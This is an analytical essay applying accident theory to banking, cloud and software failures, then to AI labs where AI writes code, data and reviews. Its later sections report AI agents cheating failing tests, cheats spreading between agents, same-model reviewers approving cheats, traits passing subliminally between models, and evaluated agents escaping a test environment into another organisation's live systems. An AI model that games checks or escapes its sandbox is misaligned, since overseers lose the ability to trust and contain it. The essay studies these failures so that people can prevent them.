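People usually respond to an accident by adding safeguards, and each one brings new parts that can interact with the old ones. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Backups can also make people overconfident. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in cold weather in 1986 partly because a second rubber seal, or O-ring, backed up the first. When the first seal failed, so did the second. The spare programs at AWS and the second data centre at TSB likewise helped cause the failures they were meant to prevent.

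Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers can also make a system safer without backups, by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, removing connections between parts, or shaping plugs so that they fit only the right sockets. These measures need not add complexity, and some reduce it. RBS did something similar when it gave each of its banks a separate scheduler. Perrow is right that many safeguards add complexity, but that doesn't prove that accidents are inevitable.

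### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they started with US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Their work became known as high-reliability research.

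Some of their findings bear directly on Perrow's dilemma. Routine decisions followed the hierarchy, but in an emergency whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor could call off a landing. The organisations also trained people continuously, had crew members watch each other's work and sent important information by several routes. Carriers used 20 kinds of communication device. So it seems an organisation can switch between central and local control, even if it can't have both at once.

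Roberts concedes that most of this research covers organisations chosen because they seem reliable. Geddes found the same weakness in studies of economic growth.

Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations owed much of their safety to loose coupling. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. The sailor's authority to call off a landing works because a carrier usually has little traffic around it, so doing so is almost always safe. At busy airports, by contrast, pilots who called off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

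Knight could have adopted a rule like the carrier's that let any technician disconnect the router. RBS could not, because stopping the overnight run would itself have left customers unpaid.

La Porte and a colleague also described these organisations as knowing "almost everything technical about what they are doing" and using technology that changed slowly. An organisation with opaque software lacks that knowledge. It can copy the drills and cross-checking, but the research doesn't show how well they work without the knowledge.

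The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the records of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. Perrow reports that Sagan's 1993 study found high-reliability theory inadequate because training was ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and production pressure and "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan also thought Perrow had paid too little attention to the competing interests of groups within an organisation.

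Perrow is not neutral about this result. Leveson and colleagues note that, since no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, the near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. Neither theory predicts how many near misses there should be. But Sagan's evidence does count against the idea that fear of disaster is enough to make an organisation learn.

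### How people get used to warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. People see a warning sign, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually come to accept it. They then judge the next sign by the new standard. TSB reportedly lowered its targets after internet banking failed the original load test, which looks like a quick version of this. Another example is the quants who kept using the Gaussian copula after it failed to match market prices in 2005. Knight's 97 emails don't fit the pattern, because staff generally didn't read them.

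In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were unforeseeable. They say that people knew the risks but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. Downer defends Perrow on this point, arguing that a complex system produces countless small irregularities and that nothing distinguishes the few that will matter before an accident happens.

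It depends on how specific the warning was. The engineer at Babcock and Wilcox had described the mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island, whereas a stuck valve or a blown fuse could mean almost anything. RBS's auditors also had a fairly specific warning, since they knew that evidence about earlier rollbacks was missing.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both wrongly assume that an accident starts when some part fails. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed."

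Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed into Mars. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how they would affect each other.

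Leveson distinguishes reliability, which means that a part does what its specification requires, from safety, which means freedom from unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant could reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbours.

On this view, safety is a matter of control. Engineers list the losses they want to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then redesign the system so it can't enter those states, or add controls that bring it back to normal. The controls can include managers and regulators as well as software. After an accident, investigators look for the control that was missing or didn't work.

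This suits opaque software, because people can often limit what a program does without understanding it. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it even if nobody remembered Power Peg. But somebody has to anticipate the dangerous state. AWS had no established procedure for the collapse of its lease manager, presumably because nobody had expected it.

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied patient safety, takes a related view in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that complex systems always contain faults and keep running because backups and skilled people make up for them. A catastrophe happens when several faults combine, so it has no single root cause. Organisations typically respond by blocking an exact repeat, which was very unlikely anyway, and their changes make the system more complex and more tightly coupled.

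The failures at Knight and Microsoft fit Cook's description well, because each needed several faults or conditions at once. But Cook mostly asserts these points without giving evidence, and the one about multiple faults is hard to disprove because faults can be counted in different ways. JPMorgan's wrong formula could count as one fault, or as two because nobody caught it. And even if an accident has no single cause, one repair may be much more useful than the rest, as a realistic test of the rollback would have been at RBS.

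### Objections to Perrow

Perrow defines complexity and coupling mostly through examples and lists of features, which makes them hard to measure. Leveson and colleagues criticize him for rating whole industries, because two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. His ratings also predict accident rates poorly. He rates aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems and mining much lower, yet flying is very safe and mining has a very poor safety record.

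Perrow can answer the point about mining, because he attributes most mining accidents to the failure of a single component. But he admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems' complexity by how often they had accidents, and he saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity". Researchers could avoid it by measuring complexity from the designs themselves. Perrow cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that did this for chemical plants and, he says, supported the theory.

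Another objection, from Hopkins in *The limits of normal accident theory*, is that the theory covers only a tiny category of accidents and is of little use to policymakers. Perrow's own definition is narrow. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he defines a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and small failures still combine to bring down the system. He recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986, but he did not count it or the 2011 Fukushima disaster as a normal accident, because management had failed in both cases.

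Downer thinks the category matters even if it is small, because it means some accidents are unavoidable in principle. He adds a second kind of unavoidable accident, the epistemic accident, which happens when engineers hold a well-founded but false belief.

Downer's example of an epistemic accident is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into 10-inch panels, with straps around each to stop a tear from spreading. Engineers had good reason to think that any tear would stay small, but corrosion and metal fatigue had weakened a much larger area. Downer argues that, unlike normal accidents, epistemic accidents are likely to recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief. He adds that they are more common in highly innovative systems and that people can learn more from them.

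Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that probably no evidence could refute Perrow's theory. A century without an accident doesn't rule one out next year, and an investigator can redraw the boundaries of a system until an accident counts as normal or doesn't. Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory because, even if it is a truism, society doesn't act as though it were true. This is a reasonable case for teaching it as a warning, but engineers can't use a warning to decide which of two designs is safer. For that, someone has to measure complexity and coupling, as Wolf and Berniker tried to do.

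### Was the 2008 crisis a normal accident?

The argument over Perrow's definition became practical after the financial crisis. Three papers in a 2010 volume differed on whether the crisis was a normal accident, and only Perrow argued that it was not.

Guillén and Suárez (2010), in *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, argue that the financial system failed because it was both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spread quickly to others. New products and specialised departments had made finance so complex that nobody had a coherent view of what their own institution was doing. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, it affected more than 700,000 parties to its contracts. Financial institutions had tripled their leverage (how much they borrowed relative to their own capital) since the late 1990s, which left little to absorb losses. Many of the new securities had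 no open market, so banks couldn't sell them quickly. Guillén and Suárez propose leaving finance complex but loosening the coupling, through less borrowing and a proper market for derivatives.

Palmer and Maher (*A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, 2010) agree that the meltdown was a normal accident set off by unusually high mortgage defaults, though they also find that wrongdoing played a role.

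Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, accepts that the system was complex and tightly coupled, but says that key people knew they were putting their firms, clients and society at great risk. Complexity only made it easier for them to deceive others, and tight coupling spread the damage further.

Perrow is right that the financial crisis was not a normal accident by his own strict definition, which requires that people were trying hard to play safe. Some were searching for the riskiest securities that would still earn an AAA rating. But he seems to overstate how much the banks' leaders knew. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept the tranches that ruined them, which they probably would not have done if they had expected the securities to collapse. Guillén and Suárez better explain why losses on American mortgages spread so far.

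### The cases compared

| Case | Source of opacity | Coupling | Trigger | What spread it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 dates | Lost | Mostly loose | A known date | Very little | Repairs, mostly in advance |
| Credit models, 2007–08 | Absent, divided | Tight by 2007 | Mortgage defaults | Shared assumptions, repackaging and debt | Rescues by governments and central banks |
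| Flash crash, 2010 | Absent | Very tight | One large sale | Programs reacting to each other | Probably a five-second pause |
| RBS, 2012 | Unchecked, divided | Tight | Untested rollback | Linked overnight runs | Weeks of repair by hand |
| Knight, 2012 | Unchecked, partly lost | Very tight | Old code on one server | Removal of the new code from the others | A halt after 45 minutes |
| TSB, 2018 | Divided, unchecked | Tight | Opening to all customers | One platform behind every service | Months of repairs |
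| Unemployment pay, 2020 | Partly lost | Loose | Surge in claims and new rules | Backlogs | More staff and time |
| Spreadsheets, 2010–20 | Unchecked | Loose | Wrong formula or full file | Trust in the results | Somebody noticed |
| AWS, 2025 | Divided | Tight | Two updates in an unlucky order | Dependent services and backlogs | Manual repair and limits on requests |
| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Unchecked | Unclear | Deletion of a live environment | Overly broad permissions | Recovery after 13 hours |
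| Microsoft, 2026 | Divided, unchecked | Tight | Heavy traffic and reduced capacity | Automatic rerouting | New update and gradual restart |

Almost any accident looks preventable in hindsight, so a fairer test is whether a careful organisation would have routinely made the necessary check without suspecting the particular fault. By that test, the failures at RBS and Knight and the spreadsheet errors were clearly preventable. RBS needed to test removing the version it had actually installed, Knight needed a second person to check its servers, and Public Health England needed to count the results it received. TSB's failure was also clearly preventable, although the check would have been more disruptive. Narrower permissions would probably have stopped Kiro.

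Perrow's terms still help explain why small mistakes did so much damage in these cases, especially at RBS, where the overnight runs were linked.

The delays in unemployment pay developed too slowly to count as a normal accident. The year 2000 failures mostly stayed isolated. Perrow found this reassuring and conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

Microsoft's outage is a borderline case. The company had focused its load tests on the wrong machines, but for a sensible reason, so the outage looks rather like one of Downer's epistemic accidents.

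The AWS outage comes closest to Perrow's definition. Several programs, each reasonable on its own, interacted in a way nobody had planned, and the failure spread to other services before engineers could find the cause. A rule against deleting a plan still in use would have been easy to write, but only for someone who had imagined one program stalling while another overtook it.

The flash crash was just as complex and even faster, and no single firm could have prevented it by testing its own software. But Perrow's normal accidents begin with small failures, and in this case no program seems to have failed. Leveson's account fits better, because there was no market-wide control that could halt trading in individual shares when buyers disappeared. Regulators began adding one within weeks.

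## Accident theory applied to AI development done by AI

Critics found Perrow's ratings of whole industries too crude. A single rating for an AI laboratory would also be too crude, because companies have automated some steps of the AI development pipeline far more than others, and each step can go wrong in its own way. Earlier writers on AI mostly used Perrow's idea in general terms. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists accidents among the factors that make every other AI risk worse, because complex systems can interact unexpectedly even when everyone means well.

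### Which steps AI performs

A laboratory starts with a research idea and tries it out in small experiments. Staff then write the code, gather or generate data, train the model, score its answers as it trains, test the result, release it and watch how it behaves.

Coding is the part of AI development that AI has taken over most. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, presumably including his own. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

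People still decide which problems to work on, but Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that the same is not true of choosing experiments. Their paper, *TasteVal*, compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks. They keep those tasks secret but published a similar, unused one, which is to pick 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts text as well as possible.

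The model or expert under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A fixed coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each participant had 40 hours on one processor. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, so it would typically match the expert's final score in about 17 hours. The 2.3 figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average model run cost $282, and an average expert run cost $9,123, including salary.

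Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented method in the 540 AI submissions they had classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either. A bigger limitation is that the tasks came with a quick, reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. The best of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

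The study also shows that AI can do work beyond that of the researcher and the coder. AI monitors checked the messages between those two, an AI auditor looked for cheating, and another model searched the literature to judge how original each submission was. Laboratories also use models to write training examples, filter examples that other models wrote, and score answers during training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

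When one model writes data for another, it can pass on more than the data appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
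2. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the original model that never saw the instruction about wolves, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. This is a very pure form of interactive complexity, because the data, which were numbers, connected two models in a way that nobody planned and that reading the data does not reveal.

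Nief and colleagues nevertheless think the effect is fragile. They trained the students with LoRA, a method that needs less computing because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on context. The student's training had included a standard opening line about who made the model, and when the test left out that line, the wolf answers fell to 13%. But the effect appears reliably in OpenAI's models when customers train them through its service, and OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method.

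Other experiments have passed on more worrying traits than a love of wolves. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on a teacher's numbers tried to hack a game in 58% of attempts. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers used a Google model to filter out a misbehaving teacher's bad answers. The students still picked up some of the misbehaviour, though they misbehaved less than the teacher. Meaningful text can also pass on traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that faithful paraphrases could pass on a liking for dolphins about as well when the text contradicted that liking as when it was about something else.

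A model can influence another without writing anything for it to read. In reinforcement learning, a student writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an AI judge's hidden preference can reach the student through the scores alone. The researchers did not detect this when they built the judge on a different model, so laboratories have a good reason to use a judge from another family. Doing so does not guarantee that traits won't transfer, however, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that they could pass through data between models that shared neither their starting weights nor their design.

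These experiments mostly used small models and traits that the researchers had planted. They show that filtering out bad content is not enough, but they don't show how often an unwanted trait passes from one commercial model to the next. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing the model that generated the data and recording which data came from it, which seems sensible whichever side is right about LoRA.

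### Overlapping faults in Claude

The ordinary software around a model has hidden interactions too. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults, which it explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of those requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second bug was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

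A workaround had hidden the third fault since December 2024. Before Claude produces each word, a program narrows the choice to the most likely candidates. Engineers added the workaround because this program sometimes dropped a word that it should have kept. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault, which could discard the most likely word. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on.

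So a system less than three years old already contained a patch whose full effect nobody knew, like the spare digit a benefits programmer might reuse. Anthropic's tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, complained that Anthropic seemed to lack basic tests of individual pieces of code and planned to rely even more on testing the whole model.

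Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case, involving three changes to its coding agent between 4 March and 16 April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning and another told the agent to be brief. The third was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour, but instead cleared it at every later turn. The agent kept working while losing its record of why it had made its earlier choices. Naur feared something close to this for programmers who inherit only the text of a program, but the agent could lose its reasons in the middle of a single job.

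The faulty change had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the same code, along with the related code needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the fault and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

All of these faults affected models already in use, so customers could notice them. A laboratory has less reason to publish an error in training, and outsiders are less likely to discover one. An error in testing did become public in July 2026. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating combined several security flaws to escape their test environment and broke into another organisation's live systems. The test was a safeguard that created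 a new danger, as the spare programs at AWS did.

### When reviewers miss the same faults

Laboratories can add more reviewers, and AI makes reviewers cheap. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. If each of two reviewers misses a fraction *p* of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is:

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both, or 10 in every 1,000. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, which is 55 in every 1,000. The second reviewer then catches only 45 of the 100 faults that the first missed, rather than 90.

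Adding reviewers may not help much. A correlation of 0.5 could arise, for example, if reviewers judge half of the faults identically and the rest independently. They would all miss the same 10% of the first half, so even ten reviewers would together miss about 5% of all faults. Assuming that reviewers err independently would repeat the rating agencies' mistake of treating a pool of similar mortgages as well diversified.

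The real correlation between two AI reviewers depends on the models and on the kind of fault. Two copies of one model share all their weights, so there is an obvious reason to worry about them. In *TasteVal*, for example, the auditor ran on Opus 5.5 and flagged none of Opus 5.5's official submissions. People checked the submissions it did flag, but doing so could not reveal any cheating that it had missed. (It also flagged none from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so there may simply have been none to find.)

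*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is somewhat reassuring about detection but raises a new worry about what happens afterwards. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, as if a program for adding numbers had to return 5 for 2 + 2. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass that test. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing the special code.

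Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

When Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the agents. These cheats were fairly easy to spot, so the reviewer might do worse with a subtle fault. Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading, because the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated.

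Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the test and nobody had labelled the cheat, 20% of agents cheated. With the same warning, 82% cheated if the check had already accepted the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating that began with one planted agent reached 30% within a few rounds, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

These results suggest that whether agents fail together depends partly on how a laboratory arranges their work. Agents that would have behaved well separately all went wrong because they could read each other's code. The lack of memory that makes agents lose their understanding of a program may help limit this. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the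 figure was 39%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task included a test that no honest program could pass, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Using several kinds of model should make it less likely that they all fail together, but a laboratory would have to test its own mixture.

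### How much slack is there?

AI development is more loosely coupled than a stock market or a bank's overnight payment processing. Training a large model takes weeks, and engineers can pause it, go back to a saved copy or start again without delaying anyone's wages. Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the company as saying that no incident prompted the delay.

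The connection between one model and the next is tighter. As soon as a new model is good enough, staff can use it to write code, generate data, score answers and review changes for its successor. If they discover two months later that it systematically overlooked one kind of security flaw, they can easily restore the older model, but the newer one's code, data and verdicts will remain throughout the pipeline. RBS's rollback failed for a similar reason.

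Scored one step at a time, the pipeline looks roughly like this:

| Step | Interactive complexity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | Moderate, since one result influences many later choices | Loose, since staff can repeat an experiment |
| Writing and reviewing code | High, with many changes at once and shared blind spots | Moderate, since staff can undo a change if they can find it |
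| Making training data | High, since traits can pass unseen | Loose before training, tight afterwards |
| Training and scoring | High, since a judge can shape a model in unintended ways | Moderate, since scores take effect at once but staff can stop the run |
| Testing | High, when agents share a record or can reach outside systems | Loose, unless a release date is close |
| Running the released model | High, as in 2025 | Tight, since faults reach users immediately |

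These scores are judgements, and someone else could reasonably score several of them differently. But overall, an AI laboratory in late 2026 seems closer to Perrow's university than to his nuclear plant. It is very complex, but most of its steps leave people time to think. This slack depends partly on people being slow, so automating more steps will tend to use it up. On *TasteVal*, the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so staff who have just learned one model's weaknesses may soon be working with another.

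*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more powerful. The delay is meant to restore some slack at the tightest connection in the pipeline, and Perrow would probably have approved of the principle.

A two-week wait is short compared with how long Anthropic's own faults have lasted. The fault that erased Claude's reasoning lasted 15 days, and the 2025 routing fault lasted 30 days before engineers corrected it, even though many customers were using the model and complaining in both cases. The wait will therefore be most useful if staff deliberately look for problems during it, using tests that the previous model did not write. Waiting also only delays the point at which the new model starts helping to build its successor.

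Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Anthropic's measures a step in the right direction but not nearly enough. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. They estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In his essay, Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and argues that AI can be built safely. The two sides disagree mostly about how hard the remaining problems are, a question that accident theory cannot settle.

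### Are AI companies getting used to warnings?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies may waste any slack they have. They apply Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs, to AI development, drawing on the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They find four causes in these cases and think all four are now present in AI companies.

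One cause of accidents is pressure to produce, which at NASA meant that engineers had to prove a launch was unsafe in order to stop it. Another is false confidence from past success, as when a company takes a model's uneventful release as evidence that the next one will be safe. A third is that departments don't share information, so a safety team's findings may never influence the decision to release a model. The last is weak independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

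Barkett and colleagues see this as complementing Perrow's theory, because it explains how people come to accept a complex system's small irregularities. It also leads to different advice. They want safety teams that can halt a release without asking the managers who are under pressure to ship it, and outside investigators who publish their findings in full. They also want companies to show that a model is safe before each stage of its release, rather than continuing until somebody proves it is dangerous.

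Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases can't show how often such drift leads to disaster, because all three ended in one. They raise three other objections to their own argument. Engineers can measure the erosion of a rubber seal, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies talk about their risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. When a company rewrites its safety policy, it may be lowering its standards or learning from experience.

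One proposed test of whether AI companies are learning or letting their standards slip is to look at when their policies change. If companies are learning, their policies should change when new evidence about safety appears, and if standards are slipping, the policies should loosen when a competitor gets ahead. Nobody has yet run this test properly. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against slipping standards, since the company lost time in a close race, but it is one decision by one company.

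Knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers at the same time and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

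## How the opacity of AI-designed AI differs from that of older systems

A slowdown would give AI companies time to understand what they have built, but how much they could learn depends on which part they studied. The code around a new model is much like an old payroll program, but the weights are very different. Banks and tax agencies also have little experience with research decisions made by an AI agent.

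| | Decades-old program | AI-written code | Weights | AI agents' research decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone ever have the explanation? | Usually | Perhaps, for one session | No | Perhaps, for one session |
| Can staff change one rule? | Yes, once they find it | Yes, once they find it | Not reliably | Yes, but models that came from the old rule remain |
| How long is it in use? | Decades | Unknown so far | Often months | Effects may pass to later models |
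| Can staff run it again? | Yes, if they can recreate its data | Yes | Yes, as often as they like | Yes, if they kept the agent and its inputs |

### AI-written code

Every method of software archaeology also works on code that AI agents have just written. Engineers can trace the code, test it and change a single line. The main difficulty is the amount of code that agents write.

AI also makes checking easier, because it reads without tiring. Even at an optimistic 1,000 lines an hour, a person would need nearly five years of full-time work to read Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines of unemployment code, and would have forgotten the early parts by then. A hundred agents reading at the same speed would finish in under four days. Reading more widely can also help find faults. Opus 4.7, for example, used related code to find the fault in Claude Code.

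But agents can only recover what somebody wrote down, so they would be no better than people at telling whether the pension fund's extra penny was a promise or a mistake. For new code, a laboratory can at least keep the agent's instructions, failed attempts and test results, whereas the IRS has no comparable records from its programmers of the 1960s.

### Weights have no line to edit

The people who remade Fogbank had to recover knowledge that its original makers had. Nobody has ever had an explanation of a model's weights, so researchers have to produce the first one.

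Weights are also harder to correct than code. If the pension fund decides that its extra penny was a mistake, a programmer can remove one line. If a model that answers members' questions gets the 1974 rule wrong, engineers can train it further on correct answers, but this shifts many weights and may change other answers too. They can instead add an instruction or a filter, but this leaves the fault in the weights, and they still don't know where it is.

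Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show why a single fact is hard to edit. To make a model get one fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, the small units in a network that each combine many incoming numbers into one and pass it on. Neurons also serve more than one fact. One neuron in an open model from Meta contributes the word "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling that neuron to make the model forget the program might also damage what the model knows about the Bible.

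Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model could fail an exam on the subject, as its developers intended, and still contain the answers.

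Models also go out of use quickly. RBS's overnight run had been in use for 25 years before it failed, so most ordinary cases had already come up. Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and by October researchers were studying Opus 5.5. Microsoft's latent defect took more than three months to cause trouble. A similar defect in a model might appear just as customers were moving to the next one, whose weights have no record of use.

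In other ways, a model's weights are much easier to study than a bank's computer systems, because they are a file of numbers that doesn't change with use. RBS could never rerun the night of 19 June 2012, but a laboratory can make a thousand copies of a model, ask each the same question with one word changed, and compare the answers.

A laboratory can also keep every earlier version of a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviour that the training had introduced. They also applied the method to models that had acquired traits through subliminal learning. Comparing the weights before and after training might reveal the love of wolves, which nobody could have found by reading the three-digit numbers. Researchers had planted the behaviours in these tests, so somebody knew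 there was something to find. Without a clean earlier version, an auditor could have every weight and still miss a planted behaviour, just as a CDO buyer who knew every mortgage could miss the tampering.

### How much researchers can see inside

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. For years, researchers doubted that they could do this neuron by neuron. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the individual neurons.

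Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this had been largely a mistake. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one open language model that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

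Cammarata thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that start with one job and take on related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as units from a second model. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

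In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The test was fairly easy, though, because the comparison was with random text, and most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron's subject. Cammarata also co-wrote this paper, so it is not independent support.

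Even if every neuron has a clear job, a model uses many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token to predict text almost as well as it does with all of them. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Reading descriptions of the neurons the largest model needs for a single token, at one per second, would take over three days.

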